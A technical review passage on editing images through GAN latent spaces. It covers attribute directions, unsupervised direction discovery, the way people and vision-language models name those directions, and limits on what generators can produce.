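For age and eyeglasses the cosine is 0.38, so the correction subtracts 0.38 times the eyeglasses direction from the age direction. The result is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, and its length is

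$$\sqrt{1 - 0.38^2} \approx 0.925$$

The correction turns the age direction by only about 22 degrees. Once the corrected direction is rescaled to length 1, a step along it moves the face 0.925 times as far along the original age direction as an uncorrected step would, so in the linear model the age edit weakens only slightly. Adding glasses while keeping both age and gender fixed requires subtracting the glasses direction's projection onto the plane that contains the age and gender directions. Subtracting the two overlaps one after the other would be wrong because the age and gender directions also overlap. With the cosines in the table, the remaining glasses vector has length 0.84.

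In the PGGAN examples that Shen and colleagues show, editing a woman's face to look older tended to turn it into a man's before the correction, but not after.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, reproduced the method with their own classifier and measured the effect of the correction by re-scoring. Their uncorrected eyeglasses direction in PGGAN changed the eyeglasses score by 0.39, but also changed gender by 0.34 and age by 0.29. Projection reduced these changes to 0.27, 0.10 and 0.10, so the side effects fell by about two thirds and the intended effect by almost a third. Some side effects remained even though the corrected direction was perpendicular to the directions for age and gender.

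### Perpendicular directions in StyleGAN's W

StyleGAN is a clearer case against treating perpendicular directions as independent. Shen and colleagues found that almost all attribute directions in its intermediate space W were nearly perpendicular. Edits in W also had fewer side effects on average than edits in Z, and over long distances they did not change hair length and face shape, as edits in Z did.

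Ageing a face in W could still put glasses on it. Shen and colleagues described the age direction in W as including eyeglasses, although it is almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. Projection can't correct this because there is almost no overlap to subtract. Projection did remove the glasses in Z, where the two directions overlap.

They illustrate this with edited faces, and the re-scoring by Doubinsky and colleagues is consistent with it. The InterFaceGAN age direction that Doubinsky and colleagues fitted in W changed the age score by 0.20 and the eyeglasses score by 0.11.

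The angle between two attribute directions in W doesn't reliably predict how an edit along one affects the other attribute, for two reasons. First, cosine equals correlation for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, but vectors in W aren't distributed that way. Second, an SVM finds only the flat boundary that best separates faces with glasses from faces without. If the true boundary bends, a path perpendicular to the SVM's direction can still cross it. Shen and colleagues suspected that linear boundaries in W may be inaccurate and suggested trying a non-linear classifier.

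### The classifier as labeller and judge

In InterFaceGAN, the same classifier supplies the labels and scores the edits in the re-scoring test. If it mistakes wrinkles around the eyes for a smile, the "smile" direction will add wrinkles and the test will count them as a success. Keeping only the faces with extreme scores reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a systematic bias like this one, since wrinkles can also produce an extreme score.

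Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledged that such a bias would affect both the labelling and the evaluation, but replied that a classifier trained on CelebA had transferred quite well to a generator trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a different set of photographs. This gives some reassurance about new images, but the main numerical evidence for the transfer also comes from re-scoring with that classifier. The same problem arises when researchers change one latent entry at a time. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) did this with generated pictures of clothing in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, and found that only a few of the 100 entries strongly affected the classifier's score for each class. An entry that changed the garment without affecting the score would have looked unimportant.

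Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used human annotators instead of a classifier to label random StyleGAN2 faces for attributes such as skin tone, hair length and age. They then fitted linear models to those labels to find the attribute directions. They wanted to use the edited faces to test commercial-style gender classifiers for bias, and a biased classifier in the editing method would have undermined that test. Annotators also labelled the edited faces, which let the researchers account for unintended changes that remained. Because generated faces do not belong to real people, the researchers treat "gender" and "age" as observers' reports of what they perceive, and they found those reports consistent across observers.

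Consistent labels can still be biased. CelebA has a human-assigned label for blurry photographs, and White used it to build a vector for sharpening the output of a variational autoencoder. Moving against this vector reduced the blur but also brightened the pictures, apparently because the labellers were more likely to label dark photographs blurry. So he blurred a large set of training images with a filter, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and took the difference between the mean encodings of the two sets. The new vector sharpened faces without brightening them. This method works well for blur because a filter can add it to any image, but no simple filter can make a person in a photograph look older.

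### Correlations in the training data

Even perfect labels can give a misleading direction if two attributes tend to occur together. White discovered this when he removed smiles from faces and they became more masculine. According to his table of CelebA labels, 17% of the photographs show smiling men, 25% unsmiling men, 31% smiling women and 27% unsmiling women. About 40% of the men therefore smile, compared with 53% of the women. (His text gives 42% and 58%, which doesn't match the table.)

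One can work out how much this distorts the smile vector. Men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others, a difference of 13 percentage points. If smile and gender make separate, additive contributions to the latent vector, then

$$v_{measured} \approx v_{smile} - 0.13\,v_{male}$$

Subtracting the measured vector to remove a smile therefore adds 13% of the male vector. White corrected for this by repeating images from the under-represented combinations until smiling and unsmiling faces had the same proportion of men. This removes the last term, and the masculine features also disappeared in his examples from a variational autoencoder. He used the same technique to separate smiling from having an open mouth, although 75% of the smiling faces in CelebA have open mouths. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) similarly balanced smiling and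 gender before fitting directions for other attributes.

Doubinsky and colleagues extended the correction to ordinary GANs and to four attributes (glasses, gender, smile and age), which give 16 combinations. In an unbalanced sample, most faces with glasses were old men and most without were young women. To balance the attributes, they generated a million PGGAN faces, discarded those with uncertain labels, and repeatedly picked a combination at random and then a face with that combination, until they had 1,000 faces. They then used the difference between class means as the direction, and on the balanced data it had fewer side effects than an SVM's direction.

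The new eyeglasses direction in PGGAN changed the eyeglasses score by 0.32 and the gender and age scores by 0.07 each, a somewhat better result than projection gave. Balancing made little difference in StyleGAN's W, where the age direction still changed the eyeglasses score by 0.09 and the gender score by 0.15, compared with 0.20 for age.

The balanced directions were nearly perpendicular, although the procedure did not require this. Doubinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that perpendicular directions might be necessary for independent control. However, the linear model also predicts nearly perpendicular directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the prior is Gaussian, balancing the four combinations of the two attributes gives new directions with a cosine of about -0.14. So the result may come from the balancing and not from how the generator represents age or glasses.

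Balancing has practical limits too. It removes a correlation from the sample used to fit the direction but doesn't change the generator. If the generator almost never produces a certain combination of attributes, there are few such faces to sample. When Doubinsky and colleagues increased the sample to 10,000 faces, they ran out of faces with rare combinations, and side effects increased. Reusing the rare faces reduced the problem. Skewed training data can also limit the range of edits. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (2022) reports that StyleGAN2 mostly generates light-skinned faces, and that edits to these faces produced more varied results than edits to dark-skinned ones.

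### Edits that go too far

A direction fitted to vectors from the prior may not describe what happens far from them. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, the signed distance from the hyperplane, nᵀz, is also standard Gaussian, so fewer than one random vector in a million lies more than 5 units away. Shen and colleagues used 5 units as their threshold and found that beyond it, a face edited for gender no longer looked like the same person. In the limit, the starting face has no effect, and they produced their most extreme examples by feeding n itself to the generator.

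Checking the vector's length wouldn't catch this. A 512-entry vector that lies 5 units from the hyperplane along n but is otherwise ordinary has length 23.2, barely above the usual 22.6.

Shen and colleagues replied that the effect doesn't undermine their account of the latent space, because random sampling would almost never produce such vectors. This is reasonable for small edits near the boundary. It also means that a series of images running from a child to a very old man may mostly show how the generator responds to inputs it never received in training. Smaller edits can also change a person's identity. Shen and colleagues measured this change with a face-recognition network, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less alike. The average was 0.61 for gender edits and 0.24 for smile edits in PGGAN, compared with 0.40 and 0.21 in StyleGAN's W.

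One remedy is to limit how far an edit moves the latent vector. Balakrishnan and colleagues first moved each face onto the hyperplane, then took evenly spaced steps within fixed limits on either side. Shen and colleagues attributed failures over long distances to the linear assumption and proposed non-linear paths. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* chooses directions from the generator's local behaviour instead of using one direction for the whole space. For some attributes, though, the local rate of change is so close to zero that noise obscures it. Edited living rooms also sometimes changed appearance abruptly.

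## Directions found without labels, and how people interpret them

A researcher fitting an attribute direction must first name the attribute and have a classifier or annotators label it, so this approach can't find a property that nobody thought to label. In 2020, three groups published methods that extract a list of directions from the generator itself, which people then name.

### GANSpace and principal components

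Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. PCA is useless on Z itself because a standard Gaussian prior has the same spread in every direction. In StyleGAN's W the spread is uneven. Härkönen and colleagues drew a million latent vectors, passed them through the mapping network and ran PCA on the results. If the columns of V are the principal components, an edit is

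$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of x sets how far to move along one component.

BigGAN, a generator that takes a class label along with z, has no W. For this model they recorded the activations of the first linear layer, ran PCA on those, and translated each component back into Z by regression. If $x_j^k$ is the position of sample j along component k, the matching latent direction is

$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \big\|u\,x_j^k - z_j\big\|^2$$

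In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 of the 512 principal components account for 85% of the variance in W and for nearly everything a viewer notices about a face. Across the models tested, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint and layout. In a model of cats, fixing the first eight components and redrawing the other 504 produced a different cat in the same pose, while redrawing only the first eight changed the pose of the same cat. Redrawing eight random directions instead changed almost nothing. This last comparison is weaker than it looks, since eight random directions carry on average only 1.6% of the variance and would hardly affect the image whatever they encoded. The split between pose and appearance is more informative because PCA used no labels for either.

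Many components change more than one property. The second component of the face model turns the head and also changes apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced this mixing by changing w at only some layers. When applied only at the first three, the same component turns the head with little other change. Some mixing remained in other edits. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Some edits also depended on the starting image, such as one that added wrinkles to adults but had little effect on children. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, re-examined the method and found its edits varied and of high quality, but sometimes highly entangled. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead of those with the most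 variance, gave cleaner edits.

### SeFa and the generator's weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no samples at all. Their method, SeFa, relies on the fact that the first step in most GAN generators is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, Az + b. Moving z by αn changes the output of this step by αAn, whatever z was. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that produce the largest change:

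$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \|An\|^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and a computer can find them in under a second. In StyleGAN, A is the transformation that turns w into styles, and stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions for those layers together.

*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on latent vectors. For a single linear layer with weights A and a Gaussian input, the two methods give the same directions. The layer's activations have covariance AAᵀ, and regressing their principal components back onto z yields the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are SeFa's directions. GANSpace on BigGAN should therefore agree with SeFa on the same layer, apart from sampling error and any rescaling of the weights.

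In StyleGAN, PCA on W ranks directions by how much w varies along them, without accounting for what the synthesis network does with that variation. SeFa ranks them by how strongly the styles respond to a change in w, regardless of how often w moves that way. Neither method ranks directions by how much the final image changes.

GANSpace, when applied to BigGAN, finds directions from recorded activations, and SeFa finds them from the generator's weights. The edits change only the generator's input, but choosing them requires access to its internals. The edits' success therefore can't show how much one could learn from inputs and images alone.

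Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN by re-scoring 2,000 edited PGGAN faces. SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, against 0.53 for InterFaceGAN, and its gender direction changed the gender score by 0.55, against 0.59. SeFa had no separate direction for eyeglasses. The scores listed for eyeglasses are identical to those for gender, with changes of 0.55 in gender, 0.46 in age and only 0.09 in eyeglasses. InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction changed the eyeglasses score by 0.24. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large enough variation to satisfy SeFa's objective. Any method that ranks directions by size can miss a property for this reason, even one that is obvious to a viewer.

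### Training directions to be distinguishable

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a matrix A, whose K columns are the candidate directions, together with a second network, the reconstructor. Each training example is a pair of images, G(z) and G(z + εa), where a is column k of A and ε is a random shift between -6 and 6. From the two images, the reconstructor has to predict which column produced the change and how large the shift was:

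$$\min_{A,R}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat k) + \lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\big]$$

The classification loss L_cl penalises wrong guesses about the column, and L_r, weighted by λ = 0.25, penalises errors in the size of the shift. The generator's weights stay fixed. Without L_r, some directions turned every starting image into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless. Voynov and Babenko also had to keep the columns at a fixed length, because otherwise they grew until the starting image hardly mattered.

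This method is closer to a pure input test than SeFa because its objective depends only on pairs of images, although training A still requires gradients through the generator. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose it because the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Directions can be distinguishable without being interpretable. On a generator of anime faces, the reconstructor identified random directions 85% of the time, yet human assessors judged none of them interpretable. The eleven assessors all had a background in machine learning or computer vision. For each direction, they looked at strips of images made from ten latent vectors and marked the direction interpretable if it consistently changed a single, easily understood property. The table gives the average mark, from 0 to 1.

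| Generator | Trained directions | Random | Single latent entries | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | 200 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 120 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Training the directions helped a great deal on digits and anime faces. But trained directions were hardly better than random ones on celebrity faces, and hardly better than changing one entry of z at a time on BigGAN. Changing single entries probably works well in BigGAN because this version of the model divides z into parts and feeds each part to a different layer. However, 45% of the interpretable trained directions in BigGAN affected geometry, compared with 17% of the interpretable single entries.

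One BigGAN direction turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to generate object outlines automatically, then trained a segmentation network on them. On real photographs, the network's average error was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that use only image-level class labels. This is better evidence for the name "background removal" than a gallery of edited images would be, because a direction that often erased part of the object would have produced bad outlines.

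### Reading a strip of images

People have to name the directions these algorithms find. Härkönen and colleagues built a program with a slider for each component, and the user moves the slider, watches the image and types in a name. Published figures usually show a direction as a latent traversal, a strip of images made by varying that direction and keeping everything else fixed.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn much about a model from such strips. In one task, participants saw an image and guessed whether a hidden latent dimension was low, medium or high. They could consult traversals or, in another version, groups of example images. In the other task, interactive reconstruction, they saw a starting image and a target and moved sliders for all the latent dimensions until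 the two images matched closely enough. They could skip a problem after a time limit.

The main experiment had 90 paid online participants, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. One dataset, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in position, size, rotation and form. The other contains curves made by adding a line and a sine wave. Each participant worked with three models that had five latent dimensions: a "ground-truth" model whose dimensions are the properties that vary in the data, an ordinary autoencoder whose dimensions are heavily entangled, and a variational autoencoder whose entanglement falls between the two.

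| Share of reconstructions completed | Ground truth | Variational autoencoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| Curves | 83% | 63% | 34% |

In the guessing task, no difference between the models passed the study's threshold for significance, which was strict because Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests. With example images of curves, participants did better on the entangled autoencoder (81% correct) than on the ground-truth model (65%). Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the dimension did. Some simple properties were also hard to judge from still images. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that hasn't turned.

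Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, for which no ground-truth model exists, with 10 students thinking aloud and 105 online participants. The best results came from a variational autoencoder trained with digit labels, so that one control selected the digit. Participants completed 73% of its reconstructions, compared with 38% for the autoencoder. The students could also type in names for the controls. With five-dimensional models, four students named the digit control, calling it "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". Only one in five could name anything in the autoencoder. In a model trained without labels to make its dimensions independent, the names for a single control included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1".

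The online digit study excluded anyone who failed all seven problems. This removed 58% of participants who worked with a ten-dimensional autoencoder but only 12% of those who worked with a ten-dimensional version of the model trained on digit labels, so the reported gap between these two models is probably too small. A bigger limitation is that the models had only five or ten dimensions. Nobody could adjust 512 sliders together, and Ross and colleagues suspect that even a 100-dimensional representation may be inherently uninterpretable unless only a few dimensions matter at a time. Their results still show that people can answer questions about a strip without understanding the model that made it.

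### A vocabulary of descriptions

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, asked online workers to describe directions in their own words. The researchers used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places. Random directions in this model tend to change many things together, so they searched for directions that change a chosen layer's activations as little as possible. This search also requires access to the generator's internals.

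They made 1,280 directions, 20 for each of 64 latent vectors, and applied each direction to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Workers saw each image before and after the edit and described the difference in a sentence or two. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 occurred more than once and 122 occurred in all four types of scene.

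A typical description names several changes, such as snow, a darker sky and a colder look. To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that a described direction is roughly the sum of the directions for its words. Let B be a table with a row for each description and a column for each word, containing 1 where the word occurs, and let the rows of D be the directions described. A form of linear regression then gives the word directions as the rows of E:

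$$E = (B^\top B + \lambda I)^{-1} B^\top D$$

The constant λ, set to 100, keeps rare words from getting extreme directions.

New workers then tested the words by looking at a starting image and four edited versions, and picking the version that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Workers chose correctly 66% of the time on new latent vectors within the same type of scene, and did better than chance on 94% of the concepts. When a direction learned from one type of scene was applied to another, accuracy fell to 39%, which the paper describes as a majority even though it is less than half. For averages of two word directions, such as "mountain" and "dark", accuracy was 44%.

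Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of word. Among the most frequent concepts, workers recognised 79% of attributes, 64% of objects and 47% of geometric changes. All but one of those attributes concerned colour or light. "Blue" in kitchens scored 100%, while "table" and "angle" scored 13%. The test measures only whether the named change is easier to see in the right image than in three alternatives, so an edit that added trees, removed the house and turned the sky orange could still pass as "trees".

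### Directions kept and directions discarded

Readers can learn little about a latent space from a gallery of successful edits unless they know how many candidates the researchers looked at. GANSpace helps by showing the first 20 components in full for four models, but the edits it names combine a component with a range of layers. A StyleGAN2 with 512 components and 18 layers has 171 possible ranges for each component, or 87,552 combinations. Härkönen and colleagues don't report how many they tried or rejected. They also searched by hand for the edits they compared with InterFaceGAN's.

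In Shen and Zhou's study, ten annotators examined the top 50 SeFa directions at each of three depths in five generators, 750 directions in total. According to the caption, 323 made an obvious change to the image and 401 were meaningful. The caption may have swapped the two labels, since it is hard to see how a direction could be meaningful without visibly changing the image. Depending on which labeling is right, either 43% or 53% of the directions were meaningful. In the layers nearest the input, the share was about 24%. Shen and Zhou report one set of counts for all ten annotators, so readers can't tell how far the annotators agreed.

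Voynov and Babenko report 83 interpretable directions out of 120 in BigGAN, but this is the average mark of 0.69 multiplied by 120. All eleven assessors may have agreed on the same 83 directions, or seven or eight of them may have found each of the 120 interpretable. Training more directions also often produced duplicates, so some of the 83 may change the same property.

Schwettmann and colleagues measured agreement between observers on 600 directions of each kind, with ten descriptions per direction. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning the descriptions of the same direction were. Their layer-based directions scored 0.393, random directions 0.375 and GANSpace directions 0.343, so by this measure people agreed less about GANSpace directions than about random ones. The differences are small and reported without margins of error. The comparison also used far more GANSpace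 directions than the 20 or so leading components and did not restrict them to particular layers. It is therefore a poor test of GANSpace as artists use it, with hand-picked edits, but a reasonable test of its directions before anyone selects among them.

If a head-turning edit works on hundreds of new faces, the generator has a direction for turning heads, even if the researcher discarded a thousand others to find it. Such selection matters for claims about the latent space as a whole, such as the claim that most of its principal components match human concepts. On celebrity faces, assessors accepted 29% of random directions as interpretable, so a researcher could fill a gallery with examples by trying enough random directions, without an algorithm for finding them.

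### Names from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can replace the person who names the strip. In *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of variational autoencoder on three sets of simple images. They made a strip of 11 images for each of the six latent dimensions and asked GPT-4-vision several times to describe the pattern. If the answers differed too much, the system reported no clear explanation.

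At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 94% of the strips in which people could see a pattern and none of the others. But the figures are consistent with 49 of the 54 strips having clear patterns, so the evidence that the system can recognise a meaningless dimension rests on about five strips. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.968, compared with 0.951 for accepting every strip. Zhu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold using the same strips.

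Consistent answers can still be wrong. In one example the system labelled a change in the wall's orientation as a change in background colour, and GPT-4-vision generally over-reported colour changes and was insensitive to size, position and orientation. When a dimension changed several properties together, it typically named only one, which would make an entangled direction look as if it controlled only one property. Automatic comparison with human descriptions didn't expose such failures well. On one set of images GPT-4-vision scored 0.875 and another model, LLaVA, scored 0.864, although LLaVA only described the images and couldn't identify the latent dimension.

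*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a later system from largely the same group, uses GPT-4o and extends the approach to diffusion models. It also puts assumptions about the generative model into the prompt. If the designer assumes that the dimensions are independent, the prompt states that two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations. This may improve the descriptions when the assumption is true, but when it is false, the prompt instructs GPT-4o to overlook the evidence against it, so the resulting name can't count as support for independence.

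Both systems rely on models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may detect size and position more accurately. In 2025, researchers still commonly named directions by hand. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods for finding directions in diffusion models need someone to inspect the images and give each direction a meaning, which limits how many directions a study can cover.

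## How far latent edits reach, and images the generator cannot make

A short program can enlarge a picture, shift it sideways or make it redder without needing labels or names for these changes. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for latent directions that imitate such changes. The program supplies a target image for any amount of change, so they could measure how far they could move along each direction before it stopped producing the intended change.

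### Directions that imitate a camera

Jahanian and colleagues worked mainly with a BigGAN that generates the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To find a zoom direction, they generated an image, used an ordinary program to zoom it by an amount α, and adjusted a vector w until moving z by αw produced nearly the same picture:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha w),\ \mathrm{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

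Here 𝓛 compares the two images pixel by pixel, though a perceptual distance gave similar results. The same w is used for every class and every starting image. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip at one edge, and the loss ignores this strip, so the training of w does not determine what appears there. Sky appeared above a daisy when the edit moved it down, and grass appeared below it when the edit moved it up.

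They measured the main object's position and size with an object detector that draws a box around it. They also tracked the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares an image classifier's activations on generated and real images. FID rises as the generated images become less realistic.

Objects in unedited images are mostly in the middle of the frame. The shift directions could move the most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. When the requested vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels, the FID rose sharply and the images became unrealistic. Zooms deteriorated past a factor of eight. Jahanian and colleagues had fitted the zoom direction on factors of up to four, so this limit may partly reflect using the direction outside that range. A Persian cat stopped growing before it reached its target size, and a pizza did not rotate at any step size.

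### Why fire engines stay red

The same direction affected some classes much more than others. A colour edit turned red sports cars blue but didn't recolour fire engines. Another edit reddened jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow. Across 200 images per class, the perceptual change was significantly larger for sports cars than for fire engines (t = 6.84), and larger for jellyfish than for goldfinches (t = 20.77). This measure counts any visible change, though, not only changes in colour.

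Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, since nearly all fire engines are red, while sports cars come in many colours. To test this, they calculated how much each property varies among the training photographs in each of 100 random classes. They compared this spread with the difference between the average generated images at the two ends of the edit. Robins, for example, take up a similar share of the frame in most photographs, and the zoom edit changed their size little. Laptops vary much more in size, and the edit changed their size more. The table gives the correlation between the spread and the difference for straight paths and for the non-linear paths they also tried.

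| Edit | Straight path | Non-linear path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical shift | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Variety in the data explains only part of the differences between classes, between 8% and 36% based on the squared correlations. The paper reports p < 0.001 for every slope, although a correlation of 0.28 across 100 classes would normally give a p-value of about 0.005.

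Classes differ in many ways besides variety, so retraining the generator on different data is a better test. Jahanian and colleagues did this with a small DCGAN that generates handwritten digits. They trained one copy on ordinary digits and another on augmented data, in which a program had also shifted, zoomed or rotated the digits. With ordinary data, larger edits became patchy. With augmented data, the digits kept their shape and came closer to the target images, and training the generator and w together reduced the error further. This is good evidence that a lack of varied data had limited the edits. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, none of the three approaches produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

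Latent edits can sometimes go beyond the training data. In StyleGAN, moving along a colour direction in W space produced green faces, which don't occur in the training photographs, but zooms and shifts didn't preserve an object's exact geometry. One likely reason the colour edit worked is that StyleGAN's later layers control colour largely separately from shape, so the generator can combine a familiar shape with a colour it never had in training. How far an edit can go therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

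### What a failed edit leaves open

If no step along w turns a fire engine blue, the generator may be unable to make a blue fire engine from any latent vector. But w was fitted to 1,000 classes at once, and a direction fitted only to fire engines might succeed. A suitable latent vector may also exist that no fixed direction leads to.

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, provide a way to see what a straight path can't do. They calculated directions from the weights of the generator's first layer, Az + b. In BigGAN this layer outputs a stack of 4 by 4 grids, so it already has a rough layout. Let P be the operation that shifts these grids by one cell, or a quarter of the image. The aim is a vector q for which A(z + q) + b is close to P(Az + b) for all z. Because z averages zero, the mean squared error splits into two parts (leaving out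 a weighting that ignores the empty cells at the edge):

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big\|(I-P)Az\big\|^2 + \big\|Aq + (I-P)b\big\|^2$$

Only the right-hand part contains q. The best q therefore shifts the average layout, which depends on b, but can't adapt to the layout of a particular image. The left-hand part is an error that remains for every direction.

Replacing z + q with Mz + q, where M rescales each entry of z, reduces that remaining error. Repeating this step gives a curved path that converges to an end point. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also tried arcs that keep the latent vector at its original length. Their straight directions had effects similar to those of Jahanian and colleagues and took about a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. Long straight paths ended in meaningless images, while the curved paths ended in plausible ones. After five steps, the curved paths had a lower FID but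 changed the image slightly less. So the straight path caused part of the distortion in long edits, but the experiment doesn't show that a better path reaches a more extreme zoom or shift.

Jahanian and colleagues also tried non-linear paths, in which a small neural network chose each step according to the current z. The straight path fell short of the target zoom, but its images looked more realistic than those on the non-linear path.

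An edit may fail to produce an image that the generator can make, because the edit follows only one path through latent space. To find out whether the generator can make an image at all, one has to examine its outputs as a whole or search for that image directly.

### Objects missing from generated scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, did both. They started by counting objects. A segmentation network assigned each pixel to one of 336 classes, such as bed or curtain, in 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 training photographs. If μ is the vector of average pixel counts for the classes and Σ the covariance of those counts, the Fréchet segmentation distance between generated images (g) and training images (t) is

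$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an older GAN), 85.2 for PGGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's score was well above sampling error. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. People, cars and fences covered less of the image in PGGAN's churches than in the photographs.

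These counts depend on the segmentation network, which may not recognise a badly drawn person, so a low count of people could mean that the generator leaves them out or draws them poorly. Bau and colleagues therefore took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest images the generator could make.

Searching for z directly didn't work. On a PGGAN with 15 layers, the search failed to reproduce even images that the generator had made itself, so a failure on a photograph would have meant nothing. They cut the generator after an early layer instead and searched for the activations r at the cut. If h is the part before the cut and f the part after it, every image that the whole generator can make is also one that f can make, because h(z) is a possible value of r. In terms of the sets of possible outputs,

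$$\mathrm{range}(G) \subseteq \mathrm{range}(f)$$

An image that f can't produce is therefore one that G can't produce either.

The search begins with a network that inverts the generator approximately. Bau and colleagues built it by training a small network to invert each layer, joining these networks and fine-tuning the result. It gives a first guess z₀. They then added a small correction δᵢ to the output of each early layer gᵢ and adjusted the corrections to bring the image closer to the photograph x:

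$$r = \delta_n + g_n\big(\cdots(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0))\big), \qquad \min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(x, f(r)\big) + \lambda\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$$

The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps r close to activations that the early layers could plausibly compute. In a test on 100 generated images, the method recovered both the activations and the pixels with over 99% accuracy.

Reconstructions of photographs left out whole objects. Church scenes lost large human figures and a fence, with nothing distorted in their place, so the low counts don't come only from badly drawn objects. PGGAN's bedroom model also turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the omissions. People appear more often than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omitted people more, and Bau and colleagues left the reason open.

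The accuracy figure shows that the search can recover typical generated images, so a large error on a photograph suggests that the generator can't make it. This is strong evidence, though not proof, because an image that the generator makes only rarely might be harder to recover. Failing on one photograph also doesn't mean that the generator never draws people. The object counts show that it draws too few people, rather than none.

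A successful reconstruction is much weaker evidence, because f can accept activations that the early layers never produce. Bau and colleagues note this and suggest using reconstructions from an actual z as a lower bound on what the generator can do.

### A car drawn by a face generator

In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) show that a good reconstruction can be misleading. They wanted to edit real photographs with a StyleGAN trained on the FFHQ faces, but inverting a photograph into W gave poor results. StyleGAN normally feeds the same 512-dimensional vector w to all 18 layers, so they let each layer have its own vector. The resulting space, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions.

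Abdal and colleagues usually started their search from the average face and took 5,000 gradient steps to minimise a combination of pixel differences and a perceptual distance. In W+, the search reproduced faces well. It also produced recognisable cats, dogs, paintings and cars, although the generator had trained only on human faces. The same search failed on a network with random weights, so the training mattered. The researchers attributed the success to how general the network's learned filters were. Filters for edges and textures are useful for drawing a car even if nothing in the network represents cars.

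The measurements show that the generator fits cars poorly. The average loss was 4.5 times as high for cars as for faces, and the cars' latent vectors lay 83 units from the average face, compared with 31 for faces. A face shifted 140 pixels to the right had about the same loss as the average for cats. This is consistent with the limits on shift edits, since FFHQ's faces are all aligned in the frame.

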